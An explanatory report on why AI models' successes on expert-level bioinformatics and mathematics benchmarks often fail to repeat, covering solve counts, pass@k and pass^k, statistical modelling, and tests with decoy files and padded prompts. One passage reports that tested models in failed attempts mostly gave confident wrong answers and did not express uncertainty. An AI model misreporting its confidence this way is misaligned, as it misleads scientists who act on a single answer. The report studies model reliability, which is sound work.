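# Brittle wins: when an AI model's success on expert-level problems is not robust

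## What a brittle win is and where the term comes from

An AI model has a brittle win when it solves a hard problem once but fails when given the same problem again or a slightly altered version of it. The phrase comes from bioinformatics, which uses computers to analyze large sets of biological data such as DNA sequences. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a bioinformatics test called BioMysteryBench. Claude models solved some problems in it that no human expert who tried them had solved, but often in only one or two out of five attempts.

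### An example problem

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, publishes its own runs of Anthropic's benchmark on the page *BioMysteryBench* (2026). One worked example there provides raw data files from twelve samples of cells. Experimenters turned down the activity of one gene in samples 1, 3, 4 and 11, and of a different gene in samples 7, 9, 10 and 12. The other four samples are controls. The task is to name both genes.

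The data come from RNA sequencing. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, a machine reads millions of short fragments of that RNA, and a program matches each fragment to the gene it came from. The more fragments a gene has, the more active it was. If someone has "knocked down" a gene (reduced its activity) or "knocked it out" (disabled it), the treated samples should contain fewer of its fragments than the controls do. But the gene with the largest drop may not be the one the experimenters targeted, because a knocked-down gene still produces some RNA, its reduced activity affects other genes, and ordinary variation between samples makes still more genes look different.

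Claude Opus 5 got this problem right. It inspected the raw files, cut the job down to fit its four processor cores, counted fragments per gene, chose its candidates, and then checked them against the raw fragments. Three other models failed at different points. Kimi K3 ran out of time while counting fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol began a scan too late and also ran out of time. Muse Spark accepted a weak match and named the wrong genes.

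A benchmark is a fixed set of problems like this one, with an answer key (the answers scored as correct). Many earlier benchmarks for language models worked like written exams, in which the model read a question and wrote an answer. The gene problem needs an agent, which is a model that works in steps, running a command, reading the output and then deciding what to do next. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and files and runs this loop. The harness Vals AI used allows an agent up to 200 turns and four hours on each problem.

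An attempt, or trial, is one complete, independent run of a model on one problem. Attempts differ because language models normally choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can grow over a long job. The agent might pick a fast counting program on one attempt and finish with hours to spare, then pick a slow one on the next and never finish. Saying that a model "can" or "can't" solve a problem is therefore a simplification. The model has a solve rate on that problem, written p, which is the probability that it answers correctly on a single attempt. Testers can't observe p directly and see only a solve count, such as 2 correct attempts out of 5.

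### How Anthropic built BioMysteryBench

Answer keys are hard to write in biology because studies of the same question can reach different conclusions. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works for some patients and not for others. A 2011 paper reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond. A year later, the Diabetes Prevention Program tested the same variant in pre-diabetic people and found no such effect. A 2012 meta-analysis then pooled five cohorts and concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. A benchmark that took its answer from any one of these studies would penalise a model for giving an answer supported by another.

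BioMysteryBench avoids this by asking about facts that someone controlled or checked separately. When a question asks which gene was knocked out, the experimenters know the answer because they knocked it out themselves. When a question asks which virus infected a patient, a separate laboratory test (PCR) has already identified it, but the solver must work from the RNA data alone. Other questions ask which human organ a set of cells came from, or which genomes in a collection belong to a given person's mother and father.

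Domain experts wrote all 99 questions. Each author also had to submit a validation notebook, a worked analysis showing that the data contain the signal. But checking a known answer is much easier than finding an unknown one, so a notebook can't guarantee that a solver starting from scratch would find the answer.

The agent works in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with a basic set of bioinformatics tools. It can install more tools and download data from public databases such as NCBI and Ensembl. It may use any method, and only the final answer counts. This allows for unusual methods, and Claude sometimes recognised a sequence pattern outright where the human experts ran algorithms or searched databases. But it also means that a lucky guess earns the same point as a careful analysis.

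Anthropic then gave each question to up to five domain experts. If at least one of them answered correctly, the question went into the human-solvable set, which has 76 questions. No expert answered the rest correctly. Anthropic checked those again, threw out four as malformed, and kept the remaining 23 as the human-difficult set. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the 23 may be impossible, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* leaves open whether a larger or differently composed panel would have solved some of them.

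### The April 2026 results

Each model attempted every problem five times. Claude Mythos Preview did best, averaging 82.6% on the human-solvable problems and 29.6% on the human-difficult ones, according to the chart values The Decoder gives. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% and 23.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 36.8% and 5.2%.

This kind of average doesn't show how consistently a model solves each problem. Suppose two models each attempt ten problems five times, and both score 30%, or 15 correct attempts out of 50. The first model solves three of the problems on every attempt and never solves the other seven. The second solves five of the problems twice each and the other five once each. Only the first model can be relied on to solve any of the problems.

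Anthropic's researchers had invited Mythos Preview to do its own analysis of the Claude results, and it focused on this gap. The phrase "brittle wins" comes from the text it wrote. Of the problems that a model had solved at least once, Mythos Preview counted those solved in only one or two of the five attempts as brittle wins and those solved in at least four as reliable wins. The table gives its figures for Opus 4.6 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. The middle column is 100% minus the other two.

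| Model and problem set | Reliable (4 or 5 of 5) | In between (3 of 5) | Brittle (1 or 2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, human-solvable | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Opus 4.6, human-difficult | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6, human-solvable | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, human-difficult | 22% | 22% | 56% |

These percentages are shares of the problems that the model solved at least once, not of the whole difficult set. Opus 4.6 never solved most of the difficult problems, so its 44% amounts to only about four problems.

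According to Mythos Preview, the fall in accuracy from 77.4% to 23.5% "understates what's happening". On the human-solvable set, Opus 4.6 tended to solve a problem nearly every time or not at all, so one correct answer was decent evidence that it would solve the problem again. On the difficult set, one correct answer was much weaker evidence. The newer models did a little better, but the difference in consistency between the two sets remained for every model. Of the human-solvable problems that Mythos Preview solved at least once, it solved 94% at least four times out of five.

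The researchers thought this analysis "held up" but found it "a little…boring", because it added nuance to their charts without taking on a new question. It is still the part of the post that matters most to anyone deciding whether to act on a single answer. Their endorsement is some evidence for the analysis because they had the data, but they worked for the company whose models were being tested.

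The solve counts are more reliable than Mythos Preview's explanation of them, because they measure how often a model succeeds but not why. According to that explanation, a model that scores 5 out of 5 "has a reliable method", and one that scores 1 out of 5 probably got lucky on a line of reasoning that it can't consistently find again. That may often be true, but a model could also score 5 out of 5 because it recognises the dataset from its training, in which case the score is weak evidence of how it would do on new data. And a model could score 1 out of 5 with a sound method that ran out of time on the other four attempts.

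The transcripts help explain why. Researchers who read those from Opus 4.6 identified two strategies. The model combined its large store of remembered biology with analysis of the data, which let it skip work that a human expert would have needed several databases to do. When it was unsure, it tried several methods and chose the answer they converged on.

Retellings have somewhat overstated the result. The Decoder reported that successes on the hard problems "typically" come in just one or two attempts out of five. That is fair for Sonnet 4.6, but brittle and reliable wins were equally common for Opus 4.6 on the difficult set.

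The same article treats CompBioBench, a similar benchmark of 100 tasks from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, as independent confirmation. By the figures Anthropic quotes, Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions, which supports the general picture of strong average performance. But these are averages, so they can't confirm anything about brittle wins. The drop on the hardest questions is also much smaller than on BioMysteryBench. One plausible reason is that Anthropic's difficult set contains only problems that everyone on a panel had failed to solve.

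### Scores since April

Scores on the difficult set have risen quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports scores of 90.1% on the human-solvable problems and 49.4% on the human-difficult ones. Claude Mythos 5 scored 89.0% and 46.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.5% and 42.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 87.5% and 34.1%. Part of the rise since April may come from a change in the test, because by July Anthropic had removed nine problems, six of them from the difficult set. If Mythos Preview had never solved any of those six, removing them alone would have raised its score on that set from 29.6% to about 40%.

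Vals AI has run the benchmark on models from many companies. In its table of November 5, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 81.11%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.63%. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 share 79.26%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has 76.30%. Each score is the mean of three full runs and pools the solvable and difficult problems, which Anthropic reports separately. Averaging Anthropic's two results for Opus 5, weighted by the number of problems left in each set, gives about 82%. This is three points above the score from Vals AI, which used a different harness and counted refusals as failures. The outside test therefore roughly confirms Anthropic's numbers.

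The order of the top models means much less. Vals AI's error counts are consistent with a set of 90 problems, or 270 attempts per model over three runs. If so, the first-place model got only five more attempts right than each of the three models tied at 79.26%.

Neither of these updates breaks its scores down by solve count, and no newer breakdown has been found. Vals AI publishes error bars, but they only show how much a model's total score varies between runs. A model could score 79% three times in a row and miss different problems each time. So it is unclear whether the score on the difficult set rose to 49.4% because brittle wins became reliable or because the model gained more brittle wins. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest Claude models on November 9, after Vals AI's table came out.

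Vals AI used another model to read the final message of each failed attempt. The tested models overwhelmingly gave a confident wrong answer instead of expressing uncertainty, although OpenAI's models were more likely than the others to stay unsure or stop without a definite answer. A scientist who runs an agent once therefore can't rely on how confident it sounds to judge whether the next run would name a different gene.

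### The narrow sense and the wide sense

In the narrow sense, a brittle win is a problem that a model solves in only one or two of five attempts. This category comes from Mythos Preview. The problem is the same in every attempt. The cut-off is a convention, and ten attempts per problem would require a new one.

People also use "brittle" in a wider sense, as *BioAgent Bench*, a set of bioinformatics tasks, did in January 2026, three months before Anthropic's post. The strongest agents completed its standard analyses at high rates, but *BioAgent Bench* describes their behaviour at individual steps as brittle. They chose input files by shallow rules of thumb, did little to check whether the inputs were valid, and were sensitive to distraction. The paper calls for evaluating whether an agent produces correct outputs "reliably, for the right reasons", and whether it makes correct decisions along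 the way. In this wider sense, a brittle win is any success that fails when someone reruns or alters the problem.

A success can be brittle in the wide sense without being brittle in the narrow one. For example, an agent might always analyse the first data file in the folder. If that file happens to be the right one, the agent may score 5 out of 5, which is a reliable win by Mythos Preview's measure. If an irrelevant file comes first instead, the agent may score 0 out of 5. Running the original problem more times would never reveal this dependence on file order.

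The word "brittle" thus covers several different questions, and the problem with the twelve samples can illustrate them all:

- **Does the success survive a rerun?** Give the same model the same files again, and see how often it names the same two genes.
- **Does it survive a harmless change?** Reword the question or renumber the samples, which is an answer-preserving change because the correct genes stay the same, and see whether the model still finds them.
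- **Does it survive bad evidence?** Label a treated sample as a control or damage one of the files, and see whether the model notices the fault, works around it, or stops.
- **Does the answer change when it should?** Swap in data from an experiment on a different gene, and see whether the model names the new gene or repeats the old one.
- **Was it a real success in the first place?** Find out whether the model worked the genes out from the data or took a shortcut, such as recognising a published study, and whether the answer key was right.

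## Success on repeated attempts at the same problem

A tester can check whether a success was luck by running the same model on the same problem again. The scoring method affects how impressive the results look, because a model with a modest solve rate scores well on one common measure and terribly on another.

### Two ways to score repeated attempts

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the solve rate is p, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. As long as the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

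pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts are correct:

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem on each of five independent attempts, the chance that it fails all five is 0.8^5, or 0.33. Its chance of solving the problem at least once, called pass@5, is therefore 0.67. Its chance of solving it all five times is only 0.2^5, or 0.0003.

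Whether one correct answer in several attempts is useful depends on whether anyone can recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run five candidate programs and keep the one that passes. A biologist given five different gene names, one of them correct, gets no such benefit without an independent way to check them.

The origins of the two measures reflect this difference. pass@k comes from research on models that write code, where OpenAI's 2021 paper on its Codex model made it standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test in which an agent handles customer service requests such as refunds and booking changes. A company can't process such a request several times and keep the best result.

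Testers know only the solve count, not p. It is tempting to put the observed fraction straight into the formulas, but this gives biased estimates. Suppose a model gets three of five attempts right and the tester wants pass^2. Squaring 0.6 gives 0.36. But five attempts contain ten different pairs, and in only three of those pairs are both attempts correct, so the better estimate is 0.30. Likewise, only one of the ten pairs contains two failures, so the estimate for pass@2 is 0.90, where the simple formula would give 0.84. In general, for n attempts of which c were correct,

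estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Neither estimate works for a k larger than the number of attempts that the tester ran.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one of its settings, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none of them all eight times, so its pass@8 was 76% and its pass^8 was zero. An Opus model completed 17 tasks at least once and six of them every time, for a pass@8 of 68% and a pass^8 of 24%. A bank that wanted the agent to work unsupervised would prefer the Opus model, although it completed fewer tasks at least once.

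For a whole benchmark, both measures are averages over the problems, and they can't be calculated from the average solve rate alone. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its average solve rate is 0.5, and putting 0.5 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 97%. Its real pass@5 is 50%, because extra attempts don't solve any more problems.

### How little five attempts reveal

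Five attempts per problem is more than many benchmarks allow, but it is still very few for estimating a probability.

If a tester starts by treating every solve rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule puts the solve rate between about 0.04 and 0.64 with 95% probability after one success in five attempts. After five successes in five, the range is 0.54 to almost 1. Because the ranges overlap, a problem solved once in five attempts and one solved five times in five could have the same solve rate, though this is unlikely. Twenty successes in a row would raise the bottom of the range to 0.84.

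The labels "brittle" and "reliable" are therefore noisy. If a model solves a problem exactly half the time, then over five attempts the problem has a 19% chance of counting as a reliable win, a 47% chance of counting as a brittle win, and a 31% chance of falling in between, with three successes. In the remaining 3% of cases, the model never solves the problem, so it isn't counted as a win.

Guessing can also produce occasional successes. A model that guesses blindly among ten equally likely options has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, and an 8% chance of being right at least twice. In BioMysteryBench, the chance of a lucky guess depends on the question. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a model is very unlikely to name a knocked-out gene by blind luck, but a question about which organ some cells came from has far fewer plausible answers. A model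 may also use real analysis to narrow thousands of genes to ten and then pick one of the ten. A solve count of 1 out of 5 doesn't distinguish this real but incomplete analysis from blind guessing.

### Recounting Opus 4.6's wins

According to Mythos Preview's analysis, 44% of the problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in the human-difficult set were reliable wins and 44% were brittle wins. Anthropic published the percentages but not the underlying counts. The following calculation from those percentages is original to this report.

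Five attempts at each of the 23 problems make 115 attempts. A score of 23.5% means that 27 were correct, since 26 would give 22.6% and 28 would give 24.3%. Among the problems that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, the shares of reliable and brittle wins both round to 44%, which is possible only with nine, 16 or 18 solved problems. Sixteen would mean seven reliable wins, which need at least four correct attempts each and so at least 28 in total, one too many. Eighteen fails for the same reason. Opus 4.6 therefore solved nine problems, of which four were reliable wins, four were brittle wins, and one was solved three times.

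The four brittle wins account for four to eight correct attempts. They make up nearly half of the solved problems but provide only 15% to 30% of the correct answers. Most of the correct answers come from the four problems that the model solves nearly every time.

If you pick one of the 27 correct attempts at random, the chance that another random attempt at the same problem is also correct is between 57% and 80%, depending on the exact counts within each group. That is higher than the phrase "brittle wins" might suggest. But a user doesn't know which answers are correct, and 88 of the 115 were wrong.

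The recount also shows that the average poorly predicts results on repeated attempts. The formula for pass@5 gives 74% for an average of 23.5%, but the real figure is 39%, or nine problems out of 23. The formula for pass^5 gives less than 0.1%, but the real figure could be as high as 17%, if Opus 4.6 succeeded on all five attempts at each of its four reliable wins.

### Are hard problems specially unreliable?

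Some of the fall in consistency on the difficult set must follow from the fall in accuracy. A model that rarely succeeds has few reliable wins, so brittle wins make up a larger share of its successes. Mythos Preview called the fall in consistency "the reliability gap underneath" the fall in accuracy, which suggests a separate problem. There is a separate problem only if the wins on the difficult set were more brittle than an average accuracy of 23.5% would predict.

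Answering this question requires a model of how solve rates vary from problem to problem, and they clearly do vary. If Opus 4.6 had the same 23.5% chance of solving every difficult problem, 88% of its wins would be brittle and fewer than 2% would be reliable, which is very different from the actual results.

The usual model for how solve rates vary across problems is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The average solve rate is a / (a + b), and the larger the total a + b, the more closely the problems bunch around that average. When a and b are both below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most problems' solve rates close to 0 or 1. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fitted such curves to pass@k results in coding and mathematics. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) then derived that, under a beta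 distribution, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k^−a when k is large. With a = 0.1, doubling the attempts solves only about 7% of the remaining problems.

Solve rates are hidden and only solve counts are visible, so the beta curve needs one more step. For a problem with a known p, the number of successes in n attempts follows the ordinary binomial distribution, like heads in a series of coin tosses. Averaging this over all the values of p that the beta curve allows gives the beta-binomial distribution:

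P(s successes in n attempts) = C(n, s) × B(s + a, n − s + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a and b by finding the values that make the observed solve counts most probable. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem, and the forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses the same approach to predict repeated success when a model may run out of its token budget before it answers.

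Applied to Opus 4.6, the comparison has three steps, again as an original calculation:

1. Describe the human-solvable set. The average must be 0.774, the model's score. A total a + b of about 0.35 then comes close to the published shares of reliable and brittle wins. This makes a about 0.27 and b about 0.08, a strongly U-shaped curve.
2. Lower the average to 0.235 and keep the total at 0.35. Now a is about 0.08 and b about 0.27. This describes a set of problems that are harder for the model but otherwise behave in the same way.
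3. Work out what share of the wins on such a set would be reliable or brittle, and compare it with the real results.

| Opus 4.6, share of solved problems | Reliable (4 or 5 of 5) | In between (3 of 5) | Brittle (1 or 2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-solvable, real | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Human-solvable, fitted | 86% | 5% | 10% |
| Human-difficult, predicted | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| Human-difficult, real | 44% | 11% | 44% |

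Lower accuracy by itself would have raised the brittle share from about 10% to 32%, most of the way to 44%. The share rises mainly because reliable wins are much rarer on the difficult set. In the fitted curves, reliable wins fall from 74% to 19% of all problems, including those the model never solved, while brittle wins rise only from 8% to 11%.

The remaining difference is small, roughly one problem in nine. For nine solved problems, the prediction is about five reliable wins and three brittle ones, and Opus 4.6 had four of each. Even if the prediction were exactly right, four or more brittle wins out of nine would turn up about 31% of the time. So the results are no real evidence that hard problems are especially unreliable, though they can't rule it out either. Distinguishing a true brittle share of 32% from one of 44% with any confidence would take more than a hundred solved problems.

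The fit has other weaknesses. It uses rounded shares, and several different sets of counts on the human-solvable problems would match them. This hardly matters, because a total of 0.33 fits those shares slightly better and predicts 58% reliable and 31% brittle. Broken or impossible problems matter more. If six of the 23 difficult problems were impossible and Opus 4.6 never solved any of them, its average on the other 17 would be 31.8%. The prediction would become 61% reliable and 28% brittle, which would widen the gap to about one and a half problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also moved further than Opus 4.6. Its shares on the difficult set fit two reliable wins, two in between and five brittle. This gives Mythos Preview's reading only a little support, because both models attempted the same 23 problems and a handful of odd ones would affect them both.

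The U-shaped curve gives some reason to trust consistent success on a problem. Under a uniform prior, a model that has solved a problem five times out of five has an 86% chance of solving it on the next attempt. Under the curve for the human-solvable set, the chance is above 98%, because problems with middling solve rates are rare there. Under the curve for the difficult set, it is 95%. These two higher estimates depend on the curves being accurate, and five attempts per problem give little information about their exact shape.

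On a hard problem, a single run of the model will probably give a wrong answer, and a correct answer may not be repeated on the next run. But this unreliability may largely reflect the model's low average accuracy. If so, whatever raises that average will also make many of the brittle wins reliable.

### Many more attempts, in mathematics

Mathematics has the best data on what happens beyond five attempts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI, with answers that are typically large integers or complicated expressions nobody would guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports on 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems in the benchmark's first three tiers.

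These results can be used to test the beta curve, since the scores for one and two runs fix a and b, and the curve then predicts the rest. The total a + b is about 0.36, almost the same as for Opus 4.6 in bioinformatics. That may be a coincidence, but it means this kind of U-shape isn't limited to one benchmark. The right-hand column was calculated for this report from Epoch AI's figures.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Beta curve |
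|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% (fitted) |
| 2 | 35% | 35% (fitted) |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 44% |
| 16 | 45% | 48% |
| 32 | 46% | 52% |

The curve works well up to eight runs but overestimates success beyond that. A beta distribution contains no problems with a solve rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that the model will solve every problem given enough attempts. GPT-5's success seemed to level off instead. The researcher ran it 100 more times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited runs would leave its pass@k below 50%. This flaw should be minor for predictions over five attempts, as in the Opus 4.6 comparison, but it is a concern when extrapolating to hundreds.

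Even 132 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would then solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

GPT-5's real ceiling was probably higher than the 2025 figures suggest, because the test itself contained errors. If an answer key is wrong, a model that gets the mathematics right will fail on every run, and the problem will look impossible. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the original problems. Scores rose across the board after the correction, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

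Tier 4 of FrontierMath holds the hardest problems, and on the original version some of the firsts there were brittle wins. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 on the tier, which together solved 38% of the problems. One of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before, and none of the other nine runs managed it. Equal scores can hide the same kind of variation. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but between them they solved eight, so only four were common to both. (One run used the web app and the other used Epoch AI's own harness, which may explain some of the difference.)

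The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote the problem that GPT-5.4 solved once, also analyzed 11 independent attempts by an unnamed model at a problem in arithmetic geometry (*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*). The solution is a chain of seven steps that ends in one exact large integer. Only one attempt got the integer right, but together the attempts covered most of what the solution needed. If each of seven steps succeeds 71% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 9% of the time, or one time in 11. At 90% per step, it would succeed 48% of the time. A brittle win on a long problem can therefore come from a model that is fairly good at every part, and a moderate improvement in the parts could make the win much more reliable.

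A single success can also be enough, since a valid proof is useful even if 50 other attempts failed. But the proof shows only that the model can succeed in some number of attempts, and that number is often secret. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To count the failures too, they built a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, each with a fixed budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other AIs solved none. These results measure what a model does with a known budget on a fixed list, so searches that spend more or choose their own problems could still produce much more impressive results.

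### Whether newer models are more consistent

A model's score can rise because the model solves new problems or because it solves the old ones more often. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, gave models five attempts at each task in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from hacking challenges. They defined "reach" as the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two of its five attempts, and "reliability" as the share of attempts at those tasks that succeeded.

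Reach grew with each generation of models on all six benchmarks in the analysis. Reliability grew on all of them except HealthBench, the medical benchmark. On FrontierMath, the hacking challenges and a test of command-line work, reliability grew most on the harder tasks. This is some evidence that later models turn brittle wins into reliable ones, although the analysis included only 12 FrontierMath tasks.

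McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of up to 999 submitted answers was correct. In half the attempts of the main experiment, the model also learned after each submission whether it was right. Each attempt was therefore already partly a pass@k measurement. When they rescored the attempts without feedback by the first or last answer only, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. A user who gets one answer and no feedback should expect lower reliability than they reported.

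Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant problems that require web browsing and work with files, and from τ-bench, where they used 26 tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k.

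Their overall score mixes several things, including how well a model copes with rewording and how well it judges its own chances. The part that concerns reruns is outcome consistency. For each task, they take the observed share of correct runs, p̂, and compute

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

and then average over the tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so outcome-consistency figures from that version are too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public results page, explains the correction.

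The formula treats consistent failure the same as consistent success, so a model that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1. By this measure Opus 4.6 would score between 0.68 and 0.85 on BioMysteryBench's difficult set, mostly because of the 14 problems it never solved. The tracker shows the same effect. The four most accurate agents, which get 75% to 80% of tasks right, score between 0.81 and 0.87 on outcome consistency. The ten agents with accuracies from 28% to 71% score between 0.55 and 0.73, but the least accurate agent, at 17%, scores 0.80.

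So a model that improves from very poor to middling will tend to look less consistent, simply because it has started to solve some tasks some of the time. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. That could be right, but small models also fail more tasks on every attempt, which raises their consistency scores under this formula.

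The two teams disagree less than their summaries suggest. McFadyen and colleagues look only at tasks that a model can already solve, and find that newer models succeed on them more often. Rabanser and colleagues count every task and include other kinds of reliability, and by that standard progress is slow. The first approach is more relevant to whether a model will solve the same problem again, but its generous rules for submitting answers probably overstate the models' reliability. Publishing how many attempts succeeded on every problem, with one submission allowed per attempt, would let readers calculate either measure.

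## Changes to a problem that should leave its answer the same

An answer-preserving change alters a problem but not its correct answer. It can reveal that a model's success depends on the problem's wording, file names or data, which reruns can't reveal because they keep those the same.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and after a change that should leave the answer the same, it solves the altered version with probability q. The model's success is brittle in the wide sense if q is much lower than p. Rerunning the original problem only helps to estimate p.

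In the problem with the twelve samples of cells, a tester could rename the data files, add a file from an unrelated organism, put a page of background on RNA sequencing before the question, or give the amount of RNA per sample in micrograms instead of nanograms. The correct answer would still be the same two genes, and the changes would make little difference to a competent biologist.

Whether a change preserves the answer depends on the question. For example, renumbering the samples would change the answer to a question about which samples the experimenters had treated. Rewording can also shift the meaning by accident, so *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 text changes meant to preserve meaning, measures whether each one does. Those checks revealed two defects in the software that makes the changes.

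### Decoy files and padded prompts in bioinformatics

*BioAgent Bench* applied such changes to ten bioinformatics pipelines, which are chains of programs that turn raw data into a final table. One pipeline looks for the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family, and another identifies viruses in a dolphin's faeces. The main score is the share of required steps the agent completes. GPT-5.1 grades the agent and is instructed to prioritize completing the pipeline over getting the right results.

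The researchers first measured how much GPT-5.2's results varied when the task stayed the same. They ran the model four times on each task, except for one task that they ran only once because it needed so much computing. They compared the final tables using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two runs each list ten genes and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The average index between runs was 0.43. For items that appeared in every run, the average correlation between their values was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

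The 0.43 is slightly too low. The nine tasks with repeated runs average 0.48, and the average is 0.43 only if the task that ran once counts as zero. Of the nine, the three with answers that a grader can mark right or wrong average 0.89, and the six more open-ended analyses average 0.28. BioMysteryBench's questions have single answers, so they are closer to the first group.

Runs can also differ in method without differing in their results. In the simplest task, which estimates the amount of each RNA transcript, all four runs used the same program and their results matched perfectly, even though two of them changed optional settings. *BioAgent Bench* suggests that choices like these explain why results vary, but this task is an exception.

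The researchers then added a decoy file to each task, and the agent wrongly used it in two of the ten. One of these tasks compares four genomes of *Micrococcus* bacteria and asks for the gene clusters found in all of them. The decoy was a genome of *E. coli*, a distant relative. The agent's code collected every file whose name ended in ".genomic.fna", including the decoy, so a gene cluster would also have to appear in *E. coli* to count as shared. The same code causes no error in the original folder, because every file with that ending belongs in the analysis. In the other task, the agent tried to identify bacteria with a decoy database of viruses.

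A single run is enough to show how this kind of failure happens, because the faulty line is there in the agent's code. It isn't enough to show how often it happens. Starting from a uniform prior, two failures in ten put the underlying rate anywhere between about 6% and 52%. (The agent also noticed deliberately corrupted input files in seven of the ten tasks. That is a different kind of test, because the right response to damaged data may be to stop.)

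The last change padded the prompt with 800 to 1,900 words of related but unnecessary background. *BioAgent Bench* reports that the share of steps the agent completed then fell by an average of 28 percentage points. The table lists the tasks from the shortest padding to the longest.

| Task | Words added | Change in steps completed (points) | Overlap of unchanged runs (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
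| RNA transcript amounts | 808 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gene activity in yeast | 832 | −100 | 0.98 |
| Bacteria in water samples | 871 | −100 | 0.40 |
| Single cells from muscle | 958 | −100 | 0.11 |
| Variants in a human genome | 1,066 | −20 | one run only |
| Mutations in evolved *E. coli* | 1,070 | +75 | 0.00 |
| Mouse models of Alzheimer's | 1,271 | −12.5 | 0.16 |
| Viruses in a dolphin | 1,362 | 0 | 0.67 |
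| Cystic fibrosis mutation | 1,452 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Comparison of four genomes | 1,877 | −20 | 0.00 |

The researchers ran each padded task only once, so chance could have affected the results. GPT-5.2's score on the *E. coli* task rose by 75 points with padding, so its clean score was at most 25%. It averaged 92.5% across the ten clean tasks, which is possible only if it scored exactly 25% on this task and 100% on the other nine. Irrelevant text is unlikely to have helped that much, so the clean run probably went badly by chance. If so, chance could also lower a padded score by 75 points, and nine of the ten tasks were already at 100% and could not improve.

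Overall, performance fell on six tasks and rose on one. If padding had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in eight.

Some evidence suggests the padding did real harm. In the three tasks that collapsed completely, the agent kept rephrasing the instructions, then quit without doing any substantial work. One of these was the yeast task, where a total failure looks unusual because the unchanged runs had produced almost identical lists of genes. But length alone doesn't explain the collapses, because those three tasks had some of the shortest padding. The one example that the researchers printed in full also wasn't entirely neutral. It described some of its content as "not instructions to perform any specific procedure", which might encourage an agent to discuss the job instead of doing it. Padding probably hurt GPT-5.2 on some tasks, but the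 28-point figure is a poor estimate of how much. *BioAgent Bench* itself calls these results only suggestive.

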